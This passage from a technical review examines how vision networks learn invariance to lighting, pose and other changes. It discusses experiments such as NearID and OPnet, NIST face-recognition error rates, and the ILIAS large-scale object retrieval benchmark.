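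The gap was much larger when random cropping was the only alteration left in training, at 64.2% against 24.3%. Two crops of one photograph share their light, colours and background, so a network can match them without learning much about the object.

Pairs of different photographs can contain twice as many photographs as the same number of pairs of identical copies. But 50 pairs of different photographs per class, which contain at most 100 photographs, gave 81.7%, compared with 79.0% for 100 photographs per class paired with their own copies. Pairing different photographs therefore seems to help in itself.

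This method teaches the wrong invariance for our purposes, though. Alkhalefi and colleagues want the network to discard logos and decorative patterns, but a detail like the star on a mug helps identify that particular mug. Invariance for individual objects requires training pairs that show the same object under two conditions.

### Does invariance spread to other objects?

No training set contains every object under every condition, so invariance learned from some objects has to carry over to others. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*. They trained networks on normal pictures of every category and altered pictures, such as blurred ones, of only some categories. They then measured accuracy on altered pictures from all the categories. They tried 12 alterations, one at a time, on FaceScrub, a set of face pictures in which each category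 is one person, and four of the 12 on ImageNet.

When training included altered pictures of only a few categories, the networks recognised altered pictures of those categories almost perfectly. This was not invariance, because the alteration itself was a clue to the category. If only mugs appear blurred in training, for example, blur is a sign of a mug. As this would predict, the networks tended to assign altered pictures from other categories to the few they had seen altered.

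As more categories were altered in training, accuracy on altered pictures of the remaining categories rose. For changes of colour, altering a few categories was enough, perhaps because ordinary photographs already vary in colour. The effect of training on blurring and similar filters also clearly transferred to the remaining categories, but accuracy on pictures rotated by 90 or 180 degrees improved by only a few percentage points.

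Jang and colleagues looked for an explanation in individual units. If a unit's activity is a for the original picture and b for the altered one, its invariance for that picture is

invariance = 1 − |b − a| / (b + a)

A unit whose activation drops from 0.8 to 0.4 scores 0.67, and one whose activation drops to 0 scores 0. The researchers average the score only over pictures that activate the unit, because a unit that responds to neither version of a picture does not help to recognise it. They checked the cut-off for "active" by switching units off. Switching off the 80% to 90% of units that were inactive for a picture reduced accuracy by about 1% or less, while switching off the active ones eliminated most of it.

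The units became more invariant as more categories were altered in training, and they were almost as invariant for categories the network had never seen altered. Greater invariance went with better accuracy on those unseen combinations, but accuracy on the categories altered in training could be high without it. Where invariance did not develop, as with rotation, some units specialised in altered pictures and others in normal ones. A network can therefore recognise a mug both blurred and sharp while producing quite different features for the two pictures, so accuracy on blurred pictures is poor evidence that the features are invariant to blur. The same applies to other alterations.

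Transfer also depends on the categories. In FaceScrub, it grew steadily with the number of altered categories, but in ImageNet it grew much more slowly. Jang and colleagues suggest this is because faces resemble one another more than ImageNet's categories do. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found that networks were much less invariant for classes with few training examples, even when training compensated for the class imbalance.

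These alterations change a flat picture, but *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, a 2021 paper, extends the design to objects rotated in three dimensions. Its networks were trained on some aeroplanes in all orientations and others in only a few. The results suggest that invariance to orientation carried over from the first group to the second. Aeroplanes have similar shapes, so the results fit the explanation based on resemblance, but they provide little evidence about transfer to objects with different shapes, such as mugs.

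### An early network trained on views of objects

An older experiment did test transfer to new categories. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer of View-Manifold Learning to Similarity Perception of Novel Objects*, retrained AlexNet on grey renderings of objects from 29 categories, each shown from 12 directions. They call the result OPnet, for "object persistence", because people usually see an object from several angles in succession. Each training example has a picture x, another view x⁺ of the same object, and a view x⁻ of a different object from the same category. With d as cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), the loss is

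loss = max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + 0.1)

The loss reaches zero once the other view of the object is closer than the different object by at least 0.1. It therefore encourages relative invariance, since pulling the views closer together after that does not reduce the loss further.

The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) for finding other views of an object. None of the test objects appeared in training.

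| Test objects | AlexNet | Retrained on class labels | OPnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, familiar categories | 52.9% | 43.7% | 85.6% |
| New categories | 62.3% | 50.3% | 85.5% |
| Pokémon characters | 60.7% | 28.7% | 69.7% |
| Invented shapes | 51.7% | 35.6% | 57.4% |

OPnet does as well on new categories as on familiar ones, so it must have learned something fairly general about how objects look when they turn. The gains are smaller for Pokémon and invented shapes, which look less like the training objects.

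The network in the middle column is a useful control because it learned from the same pictures as OPnet but was trained to predict class labels. It became worse at telling objects apart than the original AlexNet. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers retrained only the last two layers of this network but all the layers of OPnet.

In OPnet, the ratio of between-object to within-object variance within categories rose from 0.33 to 0.54, which raises the share of variance due to object identity from about 25% to 35%. Shuffled labels would give about 8%. The search works well even though most of the variance is still between views of the same object, which did not collapse to a single point.

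On a collection of photographs of 1,000 real objects, OPnet was only slightly better than AlexNet. Lin and colleagues explain that OPnet's advantage lies in separating objects of the same category, and this collection is not organised by category. They also mention changes in lighting and scale, which OPnet's training did not cover.

### Matching one cube under changing light

Ernst, López and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, trained a small network to ignore lighting. Colour constancy is the ability to see an object as having much the same colour in different light. They rendered 1,000 pictures of each of 50 cubes, which differ only in hue. Each cube sits on a grey floor, surrounded by eight spotlights. In every picture, each spotlight has a one-half chance of being off, and otherwise has a random brightness and one of seven colours.

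Training rewarded the network for giving similar features to successive pictures of a cube and different features to the other pictures in the batch. A linear probe on these features then identified the cube better than a linear probe on the raw pixels, and better than a network of the same design trained directly to name the cubes.

A second probe predicted the colour of each spotlight. Its accuracy fell from layer to layer and ended far below its accuracy on raw pixels, but never dropped below 50%. Random guessing among seven colours and "off" would be right 12.5% of the time, so Ernst and colleagues conclude that the network keeps some information about the lighting.

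That baseline seems too low. Each spotlight is off half the time, so a probe that always output "off" would be right about half the time. An accuracy only slightly above 50% would be weak evidence that the network retained lighting information. The fall in accuracy across the layers is clearer evidence, and shows that training removed much of the lighting information that a linear probe can detect.

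There is still good reason to expect some information about the lighting to remain, at least until late in the network. A reddish patch could be a red cube in white light or a white cube in red light, and the grey floor helps to distinguish the two. When Ernst and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels, it gave large weights to the edge where the cube meets the floor, in effect comparing their colours. A network has to use the lighting to work out the cube's colour. The theory of optimal encoders showed that accurate prediction alone does not require the network to discard that information afterwards.

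The experiment uses only one shape, one viewpoint and pictures 32 pixels square. It shows that such training can work, but not how well it would work on photographs of cluttered scenes.

### Training against near-identical objects

Cvejic and colleagues, whose triplet test showed how strongly backgrounds affect existing encoders, also used their pictures for training. For each object, they had two or three generated pictures with different backgrounds. They also had 316,505 distractors, in which one of four image generators had painted a similar object over the original.

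Every pair of pictures of an object gives two margins, because the distractor can share the background of either picture. An object with two pictures therefore has two margins and an object with three has six, and an object counts towards the sample success rate only if all its margins are positive. For the frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, 48.8% of the margins were positive. If these were scattered at random, about 16% of the objects would pass (assuming that two thirds have two pictures and one third have three, as in the whole collection), but 30.7% did. SigLIP 2 therefore does consistently well on some objects and badly on others.

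Cvejic and colleagues left SigLIP 2 unchanged and trained only a new final step that combines its patch vectors into one summary. This step contains about 3.6% of the network's parameters, and training it took 6.5 hours on one graphics processor. The resulting system, NearID, learns to rank other pictures of the same object as most similar, followed by the painted-in distractors and then pictures of unrelated objects.

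The loss has two parts. Let s(a, y) be the cosine similarity between a picture a and another picture y, divided by 0.07. For another picture p of the same object and a distractor r,

discrimination = −log [exp s(a, p) / Σ exp s(a, y)]

ranking = log [1 + exp(m − s(a, r))], where m = log Σ exp s(a, b)

In the discrimination term, y runs over p and all its competitors, including the distractors. This term trains the network to score p above the others. In the ranking term, b runs over pictures of other objects in the batch, and m acts as a smooth maximum of their similarities. This term discourages the network from pushing a similar mug as far away as a lorry. The total loss is the discrimination term plus half the ranking term, averaged over the training examples.

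After training, the sample success rate rose from 30.7% to 99.2%. The encoder had not changed, so its patch vectors must already have contained the information needed to tell these objects apart, as with VGGT. The original summary did not give that information enough weight.

Cvejic and colleagues also tried other kinds of training. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each encoder's similarity scores and people's judgements of how well an AI-generated picture preserves its subject.

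| Training of the final step | Sample success rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (SigLIP 2) | 30.7% | 0.516 |
| Standard contrastive loss, no distractors | 61.0% | 0.555 |
| NearID without the ranking term | 99.6% | 0.229 |
| Full NearID | 99.2% | 0.545 |

Without the ranking term, the system almost always chose the right object, but its features matched human judgments of how similar two objects look much less closely. A system can therefore score almost perfectly on the triplet test even when its features are seriously damaged.

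Although Cvejic and colleagues trained NearID only on rigid objects, its agreement with people's judgements rose by 0.105 for pictures of animals and 0.065 for pictures of humans. It fell by 0.092 for pictures judged on their style. They expected this fall because the training included no stylised pictures, and they take it as a sign that the gains reflect identity. The fall is also a drawback for anyone who needs to compare styles.

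The training data largely determine which differences the system can detect. Cvejic and colleagues also trained NearID on pictures in which a generator had changed only one part of an object, such as the toe of a boot. On a separate test of such edits, the full NearID passed 35% of samples, and SigLIP 2 passed none. Without the part edits in training, NearID passed 4%. When it was trained with the part edits but without whole-object distractors, it passed 49%, and its success rate on whole objects fell to 58.3%.

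### What painted-in distractors may teach

Painting in an object can leave a visible join or an unusual texture. Only the distractors are edited this way, so a network could learn to reject edited pictures rather than pictures of different objects. This concern is realistic given the evidence that encoders record slight traces of image processing.

During training, Cvejic and colleagues often blacked out the background, most often around distractors, to hide the joins. They also used several generators. When they trained with distractors from only one generator and without the part edits, the success rate was 86.9%, compared with 98.4% for four settings of two generators. This suggests that the system had partly learned patterns specific to the single generator.

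Full NearID scored 99.3% on distractors from two generators that had supplied no whole-object distractors for training, and 99.0% on distractors from familiar generators. One of the two, SDXL, had made the part edits in the training data. The other, PowerPaint, had not, so it is a better test, and NearID scored 99.2% on it. The system therefore probably does not rely on the marks of particular generators, but it could still rely on something that all painted-in objects share.

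Removing the background raised SigLIP 2's success rate from 30.7% to 64.7% and lowered NearID's only from 99.2% to 95.3%. NearID therefore does not depend on the join between the object and the background, though it could still be using traces inside the painted object, which this test does not remove. Its better agreement with people on animals and humans is some evidence that it really learned about identity, but the improvement is modest. A test on real photographs of similar objects in the same places, such as those in CUTE, would be more convincing because the distractors are not painted in.

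### What invariance costs

Greater invariance could remove information that another task needs. In *EquiCaps*, Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) used rendered objects from 55 categories to test how well each network's features identify an object's category, and how well they predict the object's rotation and the colours of the floor and light. The score for rotation and colour is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

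| Training | Category accuracy | Rotation (R²) | Colour (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 84.3% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SimCLR | 86.7% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| SimCLR with AugSelf | 87.4% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| EquiCaps | 83.2% | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Supervised, one network per task | 86.5% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

VICReg and SimCLR learn by making the features of different views of the same image agree. They lose much of the information about colour and a moderate amount about rotation. AugSelf adds the task of predicting how two views differ. It raised SimCLR's rotation score from 0.52 to 0.75 without reducing its accuracy at naming categories, so keeping information about pose need not worsen recognition. The colour score hardly changed, which suggests that the extra task preserved only some kinds of information.

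EquiCaps, a network designed by Konstantinou and colleagues, has separate outputs for what is present and for its pose. It has the best rotation score but is less accurate than SimCLR at naming categories. How much information the features retain also depends on the data. When the researchers made the objects change position as well, VICReg's colour score rose from 0.10 to 0.50. Neither version of the data tests whether the features distinguish two similar mugs.

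The effect of such training also depends on the layer it is applied to. In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) encouraged features to change predictably when a picture is rotated by 90 degrees, flipped or rescaled. The closer to the output they imposed this, the less accurate the network became on ImageNet. They then imposed it on the patch vectors of a middle layer and trained the final vector for invariance as usual. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.84 percentage points for MoCo v3, and the precision of object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them, rose by 1.7 points. The two goals therefore seem to conflict mainly when the same final vector has to meet both.

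*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* reports that using changes in lighting as a training signal, rather than only suppressing them, gave better results on later tasks than standard contrastive training with the same architecture and budget.

Ordinary training leaves much of the pose information in a network's features. *PoseBench* (2026) tested 31 encoder variants from ten families by using their features to retrieve rendered views in a similar pose. Pose information was widespread, although few of the usual training objectives require it, and it did not increase steadily with encoder size.

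The risk is greatest when the network is trained to ignore a useful difference. In experiments with controlled pictures, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that performance on a new task depended strongly on whether the network had learned the invariances the task requires. This mattered more than the number of training pictures, the architecture or how the old and new classes were related.

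Colour shows how this can affect individual objects. Self-supervised training often shifts all the hues in a picture at random. Ernst and colleagues trained a comparison network this way, with shifts of up to a fifth of the colour circle in either direction. Their 50 cubes are spaced only a fiftieth of the circle apart, so a shift can give a cube the hue of another ten places away. As one would expect, this network was much worse at identifying the cubes than the one trained with changing spotlights.

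The same shifts could erase the difference between our two mugs. Blue and green are about a third of the colour circle apart, so shifting them in opposite directions can give both stars the same hue while the white mugs stay white. A coloured lamp would also tint the white parts, so a network could use them to correct for the light and still tell the stars apart.

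## Recognition systems for faces, vehicles, places and products

Some systems exist only to match photographs of the same person, place or object. Developers train a face recognition network, for example, on many photographs of each person. These systems are the most favourable case for the conjecture, because if features stay nearly the same anywhere, they should do so here.

### Deciding with a threshold

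Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, explain how face recognition works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such systems. The software computes a feature vector for each photograph, which the industry calls a template, and then a similarity score s for the two vectors. The owner of the system chooses a threshold t, and the system reports a match if s is at or above t. It can make two kinds of error:

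false match rate = share of pairs showing different people with s ≥ t

false non-match rate = share of pairs showing the same person with s < t

Adjusting the threshold to lower the false match rate raises the false non-match rate, so neither rate means much alone. An encoder that gave every photograph the same vector would have a false non-match rate of 0% and a false match rate of 100%.

In this invented example, every search returns the right person first, yet no single threshold works for both people.

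| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two photographs of this person | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Highest similarity to anyone else | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the threshold is low enough for the system to accept Anna's two photographs as a match, the system also accepts Ben's photograph paired with his lookalike's. When the rates of both errors are low at one threshold, nearly all pairs of photographs of the same person must be more similar than nearly all pairs of different people, which is good evidence for relative invariance.

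### Official tests of face recognition

NIST publishes results for one face recognition algorithm from each of 451 developers. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by Neurotechnology, which sells such software, gives the figures as of October 19, 2026. The best result in each row may come from a different developer.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
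| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The fourth row is very strong evidence for relative invariance. Border officers photograph people with webcams in uneven light, so the camera, lighting and pose all differ from those of the visa photograph. The best algorithm still misses only about one matching pair in 400.

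Not all face recognition algorithms have this tolerance. The median one misses 16 times as many of those pairs. The tolerance is also fairly recent. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The newer algorithms had about the same error rates on mugshots, but less than a third of the older ones' error rates on heads turned more than 45 degrees. Klare, who works for the face recognition company ROC, suspects that many of the remaining mugshot errors involve identical twins, poor pictures or wrong labels.

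Kiosk photographs are much harder to match, even when a higher false match rate is allowed. Nobody supervises the camera, many faces tilt downwards, and some are partly outside the frame or have other faces behind them. Some errors may therefore come from facial detail missing from the photograph, or from the software picking the wrong face, rather than from unstable features. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

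Grother and colleagues explain that dark skin reflects less light, so a badly exposed photograph can also lose the detail that an algorithm needs. For one American algorithm, the false non-match rate ranged from 0.16% to 0.54% depending on people's country of birth.

Ageing changes the person as well as the photograph. The best face recognition algorithms can match photographs of an adult taken 12 years apart. But Grother and colleagues report that algorithms often fail to match a photograph of someone at 12 to one taken at 22, though they rarely fail between 22 and 32.

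### Lookalikes and large searches

In the tests that Neurotechnology summarises, pairs of different people always have the same sex, but nobody chose them to look alike. Compared with the blue-star and green-star mugs, most of these pairs are easy to tell apart. Identical twins are more like the mugs, and Klare doubts that algorithms will ever distinguish twins using photographs alone. Sisters can also be hard to tell apart. Ngan's picture was in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, and when she and her colleagues searched it with a picture of her sister, ten algorithms returned Ngan as the top match, although with weak scores.

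Database size creates a similar problem. At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing a photograph with 12 million strangers would give about 12 false matches, so searches need a stricter threshold than one-to-one checks do. Good algorithms can score true matches above that threshold. In an example from Grother and colleagues, a search of 12 million portraits with a full-profile picture ranked the same person's portrait first, with a high score. They selected this example, and some of their harder pictures gave weak matches or none in the top 50. More broadly, Klare reports that several algorithms return the right person first about 95% of the time from a database of 1.6 million when one of the two pictures, the query or the stored mugshot, is a front view and the other is a profile.

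A face search has a top result even when the right person is not in the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face matches as of March 2026.

### Faces in video

NIST also tests searches with video of people who are not posing for the camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage.

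| Setting | People missed, 2015 | People missed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 9% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 35% | 5% |
| Television journalism | 62% | 20% |

The rows are not comparable because the settings allow different numbers of false positives. Recognizing faces in television footage remains hard even though the database contains only 935 people. Hom and colleagues attribute this to faces turned far to the side and to reference pictures taken in equally uncontrolled conditions.

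Successful recognition in video is weaker evidence that features stay the same than successful recognition in single photographs. The software can choose the clearest frames or combine several, and a person counts as found if any part of the clip gives a match. The software could therefore do well even if the features of most frames were far from those of the reference picture.

The newer test, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), includes conditions that are rare in photographs of mugs, such as steep camera angles, compressed video and distances of over 300 metres, at which moving air can distort the picture. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was still possible at 300 metres, even with strong turbulence, but accuracy fell considerably at 650 metres and beyond.

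### Pose in the feature vector

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, tested whether face features still contain the pose. They used two networks trained to name over 10,000 people, one giving 320 numbers per photograph and the other 512. They trained linear classifiers on the features of 18,000 pictures and tested them on 6,502 others, all from a collection of 500 people.

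| What the classifier predicted | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the head to the side, from 0° to 90° | Within 8.1° | Within 8.6° |
| Head level, or tilted up or down | 77.0% right | 71.5% right |
| Still photograph or video frame | 87.1% right | 93.3% right |

The tilt result is hard to judge without a baseline, because most of the faces were level and always answering "level" would have been right more than half the time. The researchers also split the pictures at random, so the same people, and perhaps frames of the same video, appeared in both training and testing. The figures may therefore be too high, but they are hard to reconcile with strict invariance.

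Parde and colleagues then examined the first network's 320 numbers one at a time. For each of 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile pictures, they tested whether the average value of each number differed between the two views, using a significance level of 0.05/320 to allow for the many tests. The averages differed for 177 of the 320 numbers (55.31%) in one person's pictures, but for only 8 in George W. Bush's.

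How much the network's features changed between views depended mainly on the person. The researchers had expected some features to change with the view for everyone and others for no one. The features for the singer Bono changed little, perhaps because his tinted glasses are easy to recognise from any side. The network was much better at recognising the seven people for whom the features changed least.

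Significance tests can detect smaller differences when there are more pictures, so some of the variation between people may come from how often they were photographed. Because a significant difference can be tiny, the 55.31% measures the share of numbers in the vector that shifted reliably, not how far the whole vector moved.

Parde and colleagues also plotted the features of all 24,502 pictures in two dimensions. The pictures near the centre were blurred, badly lit, partly covered or taken from extreme angles. Such a plot can distort distances, but if poor pictures of different people do have similar, average features, a system could mistake two people for the same person because both pictures are poor.

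### How matching works when pose remains

A turn of the head, like a small shift caused by the camera, does little harm if a change of person moves the features much further. Suppose that two ordinary people's feature vectors differ by 1 unit in each of 100 independent directions, so that they are √100 = 10 units apart, and that turning a head from front to profile moves its vector 3 units in yet another direction.

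| Pair of photographs | Distance |
|---|---|
| Same person, front and profile | 3 |
| Two ordinary people, both from the front | 10 |
| Twins who differ in only four directions, both from the front | 2 |

A cut-off of 6 units accepts the first pair and rejects the second, while a linear probe can recover the pose perfectly. The same cut-off fails for the twins. If the 3 units were spread evenly over 177 of the vector's numbers, each would change by only about 0.23, which a significance test could detect with enough pictures. A network can therefore match people very accurately even though more than half of the numbers in its vector change with the view.

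Parde and colleagues similarly suggest that networks may succeed by encoding both identity and image properties in a way that lets a later step separate them. But their results don't fit a perfectly factorised code, because they found that the effect of a turn varied from person to person, whereas in the example it moves everybody's vector in the same way.

The pose measurements come from 2016 networks, while the lowest error rates come from recent commercial algorithms. NIST tests those algorithms as black boxes, so its results don't show how much pose information the best current features contain.

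### Vehicles and landmarks

Cars of the same model and colour can differ only in small details, so vehicle re-identification is closer to the example of the two mugs than most face matching is. Kotar and colleagues, who built CUTE, tested how well SpCL, a re-identification method, transfers from one collection of traffic pictures to another. They compared it with DINOv2, which had no special training on vehicles.

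| Share of searches with the right vehicle first | VeRi | CityFlow |
|---|---|---|
| SpCL, moved between collections | 43.0% | 26.7% |
| DINOv2, background cropped | 44.6% | 33.5% |
| Both combined | 46.1% | 32.6% |

The specialist has no advantage over the general encoder here. Kotar and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of such methods to differences in lighting, camera angle and clutter, which should not affect invariant features. The tolerance SpCL learned seems partly specific to the cameras in its training data. However, the CityFlow figures come from only 100 vehicles, and the comparison omits SpCL's score on the collection it learned from, which would show how much performance it loses on a new one.

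Photographs of places raise the question of whether the surroundings count as part of the object, since they help to identify where a church is but are a nuisance when recognizing a mug. Many tests of place recognition use landmarks, and training on landmarks improves results on these tests a great deal. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues compared many encoders on several collections and found that those tuned to landmarks or products usually led by a wide margin on their own kind of object, but did poorly on ILIAS, which mixes many kinds.

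A general encoder can be especially good at some kinds of object. DINOv2's training pictures include landmark and art collections, and it beats the image-text encoder SigLIP on architecture and sculptures in ILIAS, although SigLIP is better overall. An average score for landmarks also does not show which conditions cause the errors or, for instance, whether a system given a picture of a church on a winter night would retrieve one taken on a summer afternoon.

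### A thousand objects among 100 million photographs

ILIAS tests search on a scale closer to that of the web. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues gathered 1,232 query pictures of 1,000 objects and mixed 4,715 other pictures of the same objects into about 99 million photographs from Flickr. Nobody could check all the Flickr photographs for these objects by hand, so the researchers ruled out matches by using photographs collected by 2014 and objects that did not publicly exist until later.

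The collectors also took precautions against traces of the camera. They used mostly older cameras, like those used for the distractors, and avoided using the same camera for both the query and the other pictures of an object. All the pictures went through Flickr, which processed them the same way.

The score is mean average precision, with any correct picture outside the first 1,000 results counted as missed. The second column gives the scores after the researchers added a single linear layer to the frozen encoder and trained that layer on a million labelled pictures from eight other kinds of collection.

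| Encoder | Original features | With the linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (supervised) | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| CLIP (large) | 9.4% | 15.2% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| SigLIP (large) | 19.6% | 28.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (large) | 20.8% | 31.3% |

As with NearID, the gains must come from identity information that the frozen image-text encoders already contained but that their raw distances only partly reflect. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues suggest this is because caption training never compares one image with another. The layer did not improve the score of the large DINOv2 model.

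The number of distractors matters as much as the encoder. With the linear layer, SigLIP scores 41.8% against five million random distractors and 28.9% against all 99 million. Its features for the objects are the same in both tests, but the larger collection contains more things that resemble the objects. The researchers also selected five million distractors from the same categories as the objects, and these were about as hard as 26 million random ones.

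The way the pictures were selected both raised and lowered these percentages, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary search succeeds. The collectors chose objects with unusual shapes, colours or textures, which are easier to find, but deliberately chose difficult pictures of them, with clutter, partial views and objects that are small in the frame. Small objects and cluttered scenes were the hardest, which agrees with the controlled tests of framing and background.

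Searching with a detailed written description works almost as well as searching with a photograph. SigLIP 2 scored 19.8% with text queries and 20.8% with picture queries without the linear layer. For SigLIP, averaging text and image similarity raised the score by 6.1 points over pictures alone. A description has no lighting or camera angle, which may partly explain why it finds some objects that a photograph misses.

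The researchers also reordered the first 1,000 results from the adapted SigLIP with AMES, a network that compares local features, which describe parts of a picture, between the query and each candidate. This raised the score from 28.9% to 35.6%, the best of the reordering methods they compared. Like VGGT, AMES compares two pictures jointly, but it runs on only 1,000 pairs per search instead of 99 million.

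Perfectly reordering the first 1,000 results would give 56.0%. So on average, 44% of an object's pictures are missing from those results, because at least 1,000 other photographs are closer to the query. AMES also worsened results for some categories, including perfume and sports equipment, perhaps because it was trained on landmarks.
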